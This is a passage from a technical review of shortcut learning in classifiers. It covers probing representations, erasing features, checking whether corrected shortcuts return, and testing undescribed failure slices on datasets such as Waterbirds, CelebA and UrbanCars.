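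Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between necessary and irrelevant features. A model that understands "not good" must encode "not", so learning the task properly can make negation easier to detect. To test this, they generated sequences of symbols whose label depended on whether the first two symbols were identical. The presence of the symbol "2" was irrelevant in one version of the task and reversed the label in another. They then varied how strongly the symbol was correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the symbol became harder to read from the network when it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to read when it was necessary.

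Results on real sentences were similar but less consistent. Balancing the training data reduced compression of an irrelevant pair of exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2, while compression of word overlap stayed at about 3.5. The probe's accuracy on the exclamation marks fell only from 100 to 97.7 percent, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the change. But product of experts reduced compression of the exclamation marks only to 42.9, and debiased focal loss left it at 48.5, so even an irrelevant feature can remain easy for a probe to read after a correction.

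### One low score with two possible causes

A probe for the core feature can help explain why a classifier fails. The network may encode the bird well but give the background too much weight in the last layer, or it may never have learned to recognise the bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues found in most of their experiments that networks relying on a shortcut had still learned the core feature. Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 46.9 to 88.3 percent, so the frozen representation must have contained most of what the task needed. They also built images by placing a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a coat or a dress, which was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network scored zero on its worst group, but a linear classifier trained on balanced data could still identify the clothing from the representation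 with high accuracy. When they replaced the clothing with cars and trucks, which are harder to learn, the linear classifier failed if the digit had always matched the label in training, but succeeded if 1 percent of the training images were exceptions.

Alavi found both causes by retraining only the last layer on edited images:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
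|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two shortcuts, pretrained network | 66.5 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| Cats and dogs with four shortcuts, trained from scratch | 0.0 | 19.0 | 71.3 |

Alavi concludes that the pretrained network mostly had a readout problem, while the other network never represented the difference between cats and dogs. A missing representation can't fully explain the 19.0 percent score, because guessing would score about 50 percent. The retrained layer must still have been relying on the shortcuts.

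Successful last-layer retraining does not prove that the new layer ignores the shortcut either. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR, including on medical data, and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while remaining susceptible to spurious correlations. Background swaps on Waterbirds likewise still changed 8.4 percent of DFR's decisions.

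### Controls for a probe

A probe result from a single model is hard to interpret. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used probes to predict a person's gender from a language model's representation of their biography. Compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, was 4.1 for a model fine-tuned to predict occupations, 5.6 for a network with random weights and 10.1 for the pretrained model. Gender was thus easy to detect even in an untrained network. The experimenter should run the same probe on the uncorrected model, and preferably on the pretrained and untrained ones too.

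The probe can also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

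Suppose a linear probe scores 90 percent on the real task and 55 on the control, while a larger probe scores 92 and 80. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 12 points instead of 35. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that with selectivity that low, we can't tell whether the probe has found the intended feature. Hewitt and Liang found that when predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

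For Waterbirds, a comparable control could be to divide the bird species at random into two sets and train the probe to predict which set the bird in each image belongs to. Assigning random labels to individual images would not work, because nothing the probe learned from them would carry over to new images.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task for always giving a word like "love" the same label, although "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be easier than the real task and unlike real language. Voita and Titov's description length avoids some of this difficulty, because a probe that needs many examples to memorize its answers produces a long message. They found that, unlike selectivity, it did not require tuning the probe's settings.

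Neither method removes the correlation between the shortcut and the label. In the Waterbirds training images, a probe could predict the background with 95 percent accuracy by recognising only the bird. The images used to train and test the probe should therefore show each kind of bird equally often on land and water.

### Erasing the feature

An experimenter can get closer to measuring use by erasing the feature from the representation and checking whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called this *Amnesic Probing*. Its simplest form is a single round of the null-space projection that Joshi and colleagues used to remove word overlap. With *u* as the direction, of length 1, that predicts the feature, each representation *z* becomes

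*z* − (*z* · *u*)*u*

The last layer then classifies the altered representation, and its logit changes by (*z* · *u*)(*w* · *u*). This change is zero if the layer gives no weight to the direction *u*, no matter how well a probe could read it.

Erasing anything may do some damage, so the control is to erase the same number of random directions. This control is weak in a large representation, because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions usually carries very little of the variation between images, and erasing it hardly matters. A stricter control would erase an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day, that accounts for about as much variation as the shortcut.

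Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, used a similar control when removing part of the change fine-tuning had made to language models' weights. They split the change into components and dropped the weakest, which narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on CivilComments by up to a factor of five while lowering accuracy by less than two points. Keeping randomly chosen components did not account for the effect, so it was not a generic result of simplifying the update.

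The direction may also contain more than the intended feature. In CelebA's training data, about 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men are blond. If a network encodes hair colour but nothing else about gender, with average representation *a* for blond faces and *b* for the rest, then the average is 0.24*a* + 0.76*b* for women and 0.02*a* + 0.98*b* for men. The difference is 0.22(*a* − *b*), which points along hair colour. Erasing this supposed gender direction would destroy the classifier's ability to do its task, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender.

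Finding the direction separately within each class avoids this error. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the problem is general. A probe is likely to use features correlated with the concept even when the concept's own features would be enough. Erasing what the probe uses can then leave some of the concept in place and remove information that the task needs.

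### Equal averages do not prove erasure

A correction can discourage the network from encoding the feature during training, instead of erasing it afterwards. *BiasFlow* does this by penalizing the squared distance between the average representations of men and women within each class. On CelebA with Group DRO, this distance fell from 0.074 to less than 0.001, but a linear probe could still predict gender with 72.2 percent accuracy, down from 92.5 percent.

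Deng, Lin and Yang, who developed the method, state that closer group averages prove neither that the network has erased the feature nor that the classifier doesn't use it. Two groups can have the same average and still differ in how they spread around it. The distance between the averages also depends on scale. Halving every number in the representation cuts that distance to a quarter, but doubling the last layer's weights then keeps the predictions exactly the same.

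The probe results need similar caution. Roughly three in five faces in CelebA are women's, so a probe that always guessed "woman" would score about 60 percent. The penalty also lowered probe accuracy for unrelated attributes in some models. With DFR, for instance, accuracy for black hair fell from 83.0 to 73.1 percent. The penalty may have removed more than gender, or made the representation harder for any probe to learn from.

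### Whether the shortcut returns

A feature that a probe can still read but the classifier doesn't use does no harm if nobody retrains the classifier. It becomes a risk when someone reuses the network, because a new output layer can start using the feature again.

Orgad and colleagues tested this on models that predict occupations. They measured bias as the correlation, across professions, between the share of women and the gap between women and men in how often the model recognised the profession. Discarding examples to balance men and women within each profession lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. They then froze the network and retrained only the classification layer on the original data, and the correlation rose back to 0.70. Compression had barely changed, at 3.6 compared with 4.1 for the uncorrected model, which suggested that the improvement was superficial.

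Across all the occupation models, compression explained about 5 percent of the variation in this measure before retraining and 30 percent afterwards. A probe therefore predicted the behavior of a retrained classifier better than that of the current one, but it was not reliable in every case. Removing names and gendered words from the training texts gave the lowest compression, 1.7, yet the correlation after retraining was 0.71, about the same as with balancing.

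*BiasFlow* includes two versions of this test on CelebA. In one, a new last layer learns from the original training data while the rest of the network stays frozen. In the other, the whole network continues with ordinary ERM training for 30 epochs. LfF is a reweighting method that uses a second, deliberately biased network to find the hard examples. "Aligned" means that training included the penalty on group averages. All numbers are percentages, averaged over three seeds:

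| Training | Gender probe | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, 30 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
| JTT | 93.4 | 81.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| LfF | 90.6 | 58.7 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| LfF, aligned | 61.4 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 46.1 |
| DFR | 91.9 | 80.6 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| DFR, aligned | 67.5 | 81.9 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 92.5 | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
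| Group DRO, aligned | 72.2 | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 |

Without alignment, JTT, DFR and Group DRO all had high probe accuracy and lost nearly all of their improvement in both tests. This fits the idea that a shortcut is likely to return if a probe can still detect it. However, the original training data also have few blond faces, and class imbalance alone caused a drop of more than 30 points in LaBonte and colleagues' last-layer retraining on CelebA. Much of the drop here may have the same cause. Training the new layer on data with balanced classes, but with the link between gender and hair colour intact, would separate the effect of the shortcut from that of class imbalance.

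Lower probe accuracy gave some protection while the network stayed frozen, particularly for Group DRO and LfF, but little once the whole network could change. For five of the six methods tested with alignment, including JTT, the final worst-group accuracy was within about two points of the result without alignment. The exception was DFR, which ended at 63.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs. The probe on the aligned LfF model did hardly better than guessing, but the model's worst-group accuracy was only 46.1 percent after 30 epochs of ERM.

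A low reading therefore doesn't guarantee that a correction will last, since further training on biased data can teach the network the shortcut again from the images themselves. To test whether the remaining trace matters, an experimenter could take a network trained on balanced data, which never learned the shortcut, and put it through the same 30 epochs. If the corrected network returns to the shortcut sooner, the trace probably made relearning easier.

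## Failures nobody described

A correction for water backgrounds may also change how a classifier handles birds that are behind a watermark, half hidden by reeds, or unusual in size. A group of inputs is an undescribed slice if the classifier fails on it for a reason the description doesn't mention. The correction did not target that slice, so changes in accuracy on it are evidence of what else the retraining did.

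If the undescribed slices improve as much as the described one, the gain looks generic. If only the described slice improves, the correction looks specific. If the undescribed slices get worse, the classifier may have moved to another shortcut, though any of these three conclusions can be wrong.

### Why the obvious readings can fail

The described and undescribed groups can improve equally because their errors share a cause. Suppose the description names water backgrounds and the undescribed slice consists of landbirds on boats. Nearly all of those pictures contain water, so a correction that worked as intended would improve both groups. The experimenter can check this by swapping the backgrounds in the undescribed slice. The slice was not a separate failure if the swap changes the uncorrected classifier's logits a lot.

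A generic gain can also be uneven. Extra images of a class, chosen without any description, may help most where the classifier was weakest and do little elsewhere. If the described slice was the weakest, the result looks like a specific repair.

A slice at 98 percent accuracy can gain at most two points, so a lack of improvement there is uninformative. The slice can still reveal harm, because its accuracy can drop by much more than two points.

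When a correction helps some slices more than others, a placebo description helps estimate how much of the difference comes from the real description's content. Suppose the real description raises the described slice by 15 points and an undescribed slice by 3, a difference of 12. If a placebo with no relevant content raises the same slices by 9 and 3, the difference is still 6, so only the other 6 points are evidence that the content made the correction specific.

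### One gap closes and another widens

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying what happens to a second shortcut when a method corrects the first. Each image shows a car labeled urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95 percent of the training images, independently of one another, so both conflict with it in only 0.25 percent (20 of 8,000).

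The study reports three gaps, which are the changes in accuracy when only the background conflicts, when only the object conflicts, and when both do. Each is measured against the accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as in training. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the images with both conflicts and miss changes in the others.

| Training | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both |
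|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| EIIL, reference model after 1 epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model after 2 epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO with labels for one shortcut resembles a reweighting correction with a perfect description of that shortcut. Given the background labels, it closed most of the background gap but more than doubled the object gap. Given the object labels, it did the reverse. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate output layer for each kind of edited image and combines the layers. It narrowed all three gaps, but it requires knowing both shortcuts in advance.

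EIIL infers groups from a partly trained model, and training that model for one more epoch changed which gap EIIL widened. JTT showed the same reversal. After one epoch, the ERM model's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two, both figures were around 71 percent. Someone who writes a description from a classifier's errors could face the same problem, since the most visible shortcut may depend on when training stopped.

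Untargeted methods can widen a gap too. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, tripled the background gap to −45.0 while narrowing the object gap to −4.8. A decline in an undescribed slice is therefore not evidence that a correction removed the shortcut it targeted.

Li and colleagues found similar patterns on ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points in their ERM model and by 36 points in a model trained with altered textures, a method meant to correct a texture shortcut. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three images, and this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars.

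The gap measures only accuracy, so a wider gap does not establish that a model relies more on the other shortcut, although it has been described that way. When Alavi repeated the experiment, JTT widened the object gap from −10.1 to −16.4, but swapping the object changed only 13.7 percent of the model's predictions, compared with 18.0 percent under ERM. Accuracy on images with a conflicting object had fallen even though fewer predictions depended on the object.

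### The additive rule

A linear model explains how this can happen. If the bird, the background and a watermark vary independently within each class, each multiplies the odds of the label by its own factor, so their effects on the logit add. As in the calculation for augmented data, the strength of a shortcut is log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training images in which it agrees with the label. This is about 2.9 for a background that agrees in 95 percent of images and 2.2 for a watermark that agrees in 90 percent.

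A correction covers a shortcut if it randomizes that feature in every training image. The feature then agrees with the label half the time and has a strength of zero. Because the features are independent, the strengths of the others stay the same. The score for the correct label is therefore

core + uncovered shortcuts that agree − uncovered shortcuts that conflict

and the classifier is right when the score is positive. Alavi proves that the same rule holds, with strengths measured differently, for a linear classifier that separates noiseless training data with the widest possible margin.

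Here is an example in which the core has strength 1.5, the background 3 and the watermark 2:

| Test group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Background conflicts | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Watermark conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Covering the background makes the model misclassify the group in which only the watermark conflicts with the label. The watermark is as strong as before, but the background no longer counteracts it. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. The model goes from right to wrong on a group exactly when the group's score before the correction is positive but no greater than the strength of the shortcut that the correction removes.

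The worst case is the group in which every uncovered shortcut conflicts with the label. Covering one of them removes its penalty from that group's score, so worst-group accuracy can't fall. It may not improve either, because a score that rises from −3.5 to −0.5 is still negative. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. If the core had strength 2.5, covering the background alone would be enough.

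The UrbanCars results fit this rule. In all eight experiments with labels for only one shortcut, accuracy rose on images where both shortcuts conflict with the correct class, even though the gap for the unlabelled shortcut widened.

Reliance can also genuinely shift between shortcuts that are not independent. If watermarks appear mostly on water backgrounds, the two carry some of the same information, and the model splits the weight for it between them. When one is removed, the model puts more weight on the other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report indirect evidence of such interactions in *MiMu*. They trained models on versions of a nine-class ImageNet subset with different shortcuts, then tested them on images with misleading shortcuts. A model trained with both backgrounds and watermarks did better than one trained with backgrounds alone, but worse than one trained with watermarks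 alone. They infer that removing a weak shortcut may increase reliance on a strong one, although they compared separately trained models and did not remove a shortcut from an already trained model.

Counterfactual pairs can distinguish the two causes of a decline. The experimenter switches the undescribed shortcut, the watermark, and measures the logit shift before and after the correction. The shift grows if the classifier now relies more on the watermark, but stays about the same if the background merely stopped helping. As with the described feature, the test also needs placebo edits and swaps of the bird.

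### What partial coverage did in trained networks

Alavi tested the rule on the Waterbirds variant with watermarks. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent but lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark conflicted. Covering the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8 percent but lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background conflicted.

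The nearly identical figures of 93.5 and 93.4 percent suggest that the background correction worked. Once the background no longer matters, a conflicting watermark should lower accuracy by the same amount whether or not the background also conflicts, as in the worked example. An experimenter who checked only the watermark group would have seen a 3.8-point loss after the correction and might have concluded that the correction had failed.

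The losses were larger for the cat-and-dog networks with four artificial shortcuts. When Alavi covered a shortcut that had been helping a group and left a conflicting one uncovered, accuracy on that group fell by 32.7 points on average. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6 percent of the statistically significant changes.

One prediction failed. Covering another shortcut should not have affected groups whose conflicting shortcuts were all covered already, but they lost 8.5 points. These networks recognised the animals poorly, and the remaining shortcuts had helped them correctly classify pictures they would have got wrong from the animal alone. A decline in an undescribed slice may therefore also mean that the classifier hasn't learned the core feature well enough.

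Alavi covered four of eight shortcuts and examined groups in which only the other four conflicted. Accuracy on these groups fell by 42.4 points on average. Of the 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. Training the network to ignore four shortcuts did not teach it to ignore shortcuts in general.

### Edits that change the label

Faulty edits can also make an undescribed slice worse. Suppose a correction targets the background, and one of its edits accidentally turns a landbird into a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird". If the watermark still agrees with the label, the picture trains the classifier to rely on the watermark rather than the bird.

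A few such edits are enough to cause misclassification. If 5 percent of the edits swap the bird and the bird otherwise always matches the label, it agrees with the label 95 percent of the time and has strength 2.9. The watermark has strength 2.2. The classifier also favours landbirds, which make up 79 percent of the training images, by log(79/21), or about 1.3. A waterbird with a misleading watermark then scores 2.9 − 2.2 − 1.3 = −0.6 and is classified as a landbird. If the correction covers the watermark too, the score is 2.9 − 1.3 = 1.6 and the bird is classified correctly.

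By this calculation, the correction tolerates 3 percent bad edits when it covers only the background and 21 percent when it covers both shortcuts. Alavi's original figures of 10 and 50 percent ignored the imbalance between the classes, and Alavi corrected them after the experiment showed they were too high.

In the experiment, 5 percent bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy with the background covered from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The bad edits undid the entire benefit, since ERM reaches 66.5 percent. The calculation explains the direction of the drop but not its size, because misclassifying every waterbird in the group would still leave 79 percent accuracy.

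The training objective made the damage from bad edits worse. Alavi's method adds a penalty when the model gives different answers to an image and its edited copy. This penalty is harmful if the edit has changed the bird. With both shortcuts covered and 10 percent bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9 percent with the penalty and 96.9 percent without it. When an undescribed slice gets worse, the experimenter should inspect the training edits before concluding that the classifier has found a new shortcut.

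### Transfer to shortcuts outside the training data

Training on many different shortcuts can have a much broader effect. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They kept those where human reviewers attributed the error to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. To confirm the cause, they generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept the cue only if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower when it was present. This left 124 types of misleading cue, each with one real picture and ten generated ones.

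They fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested them on types of cue that were not in the fine-tuning data. One control used a similar number of ordinary questions. All numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen cues | Qwen, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
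| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Real pictures with misleading cues | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures raised accuracy on real pictures with unseen cues by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions raised it by 7 points for Llama and not at all for Qwen, so fine-tuning alone explains little of the gain. Each test set had only about 25 real pictures, but the differences are far too large to be explained by the small samples.

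Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 and 14 points. In the fine-tuning data, the answer suggested by the most prominent cue is always wrong, so a model could do well by avoiding that answer. This would be a new shortcut that produces both the gain on misleading pictures and the loss on ordinary ones. Testing the models on generated pictures in which the prominent cue points to the correct answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

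Yang and colleagues' results may differ from Alavi's on eight shortcuts because of the variety of the training data, the models, or both. Yang and colleagues used dozens of types of cue and large pretrained models, while Alavi used four artificial marks and a small network that could barely recognise the animals. Transfer is possible, so a gain on undescribed slices could still come from the content of the guidance. But Alavi's experiment, which showed no transfer, is the closer comparison for a correction that names a single feature.

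### Choosing the slices

The experimenter should choose the undescribed slices before retraining. Among dozens of candidates, some will improve and others will decline by chance, so an experimenter who chose afterwards could find slices to support any conclusion.

Selecting slices from the original model's errors can inflate later gains, as with Clarify's ImageNet phrases, even if this is done before the correction. The 124 real pictures in SpuriVerse were a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes, including accidental ones. GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent on them, tied for the lowest of 15 models, and 47.0 percent on generated pictures with the same types of cue, the third highest. The generated pictures are simpler, but no other model gained as much. The errors can suggest a slice, but the accuracies before and after the correction should come from fresh examples.

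It also helps to find the slices by a different method from the one that produced the description. If the same person examines the same errors with the same image-text model, the second slice may show the same failure as the first, and failures that the model can't represent will be missing from both.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) offers one alternative, which requires a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For the misclassified validation images, CB-SLICE finds the concepts that would most change the class prediction if altered. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts and labels each cluster with the concepts that matter most for membership.

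CB-SLICE was evaluated by matching each known error group with the most similar discovered cluster and counting how many of the cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. On Waterbirds, with concept and class predictions trained jointly, the share was 83 percent for CB-SLICE and 62 percent for Domino, the best competing method, which clusters errors using CLIP.

CB-SLICE also found a cluster of landbirds that the model had misclassified as medium-sized. About 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so size can also act as a shortcut. But the cluster's labels include a lake background as well, so it would be a poor test of undescribed failures for a correction that names water, unless the experimenter separated size from background.

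The method can only find failures that its list of concepts covers, and a bottleneck model may fail on different images from the classifier under test. Konforti and colleagues checked clusters outside the known groups only by inspection. Gao and colleagues warn that automatic clusters can overfit a few mistakes, and the groups their users found had failure rates two to three times as high as the groups Domino found. Before using a cluster as a slice, the experimenter should collect new images that match its description and confirm that the original classifier fails on them too.

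Finally, the described and undescribed slices should have similar accuracy before the correction. If this isn't possible, changes in the odds of a correct answer are easier to compare than changes in percentage points. A rise from 60 to 75 percent doubles the odds, and so does a rise from 90 to 94.7 percent.

### What overall accuracy predicts

A better classifier usually improves on most slices, so part of the gain on any one slice is expected. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) showed how to subtract the expected part in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted the accuracy of ImageNet models on the standard test set against their accuracy on other test sets, with both axes on a logit scale, and fitted a line to the 78 models without special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the other test set minus the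 accuracy the line predicts.

For a slice, the experimenter can train several uncorrected classifiers that differ in size or training time. Suppose one scores 90 percent overall and 60 on the slice, and another scores 95 and 75. The line through these points predicts 68 percent on the slice for a classifier with 93 percent overall accuracy. If a correction raises the first classifier to 93 percent overall and 78 on the slice, a generally better model would have gained 8 of those 18 points on the slice, and the other 10 are the effective robustness. Repeating this for each undescribed slice shows which of them gained more than expected, even if the raw gains differ.

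A real test needs more than two uncorrected models, because the line may fit badly. The fit was almost perfect for a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but the line bent sharply for ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply among the better ones. A slice made up of one model's errors can bend the line in the same way.

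Effective robustness also doesn't control for every generic effect. Class balancing can raise accuracy on a rare group while lowering overall accuracy, which puts a model above the trend line even without a language description of the shortcut. The same plot should therefore include the balanced and placebo-corrected models.

A correction can score well on this measure by making the classifier worse. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on difficult video frames. Yet the ResNet-50 models among them were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than the models they were derived from. The experimenter should therefore also report the plain change in slice accuracy, and count a slice as improved only if both numbers are positive.
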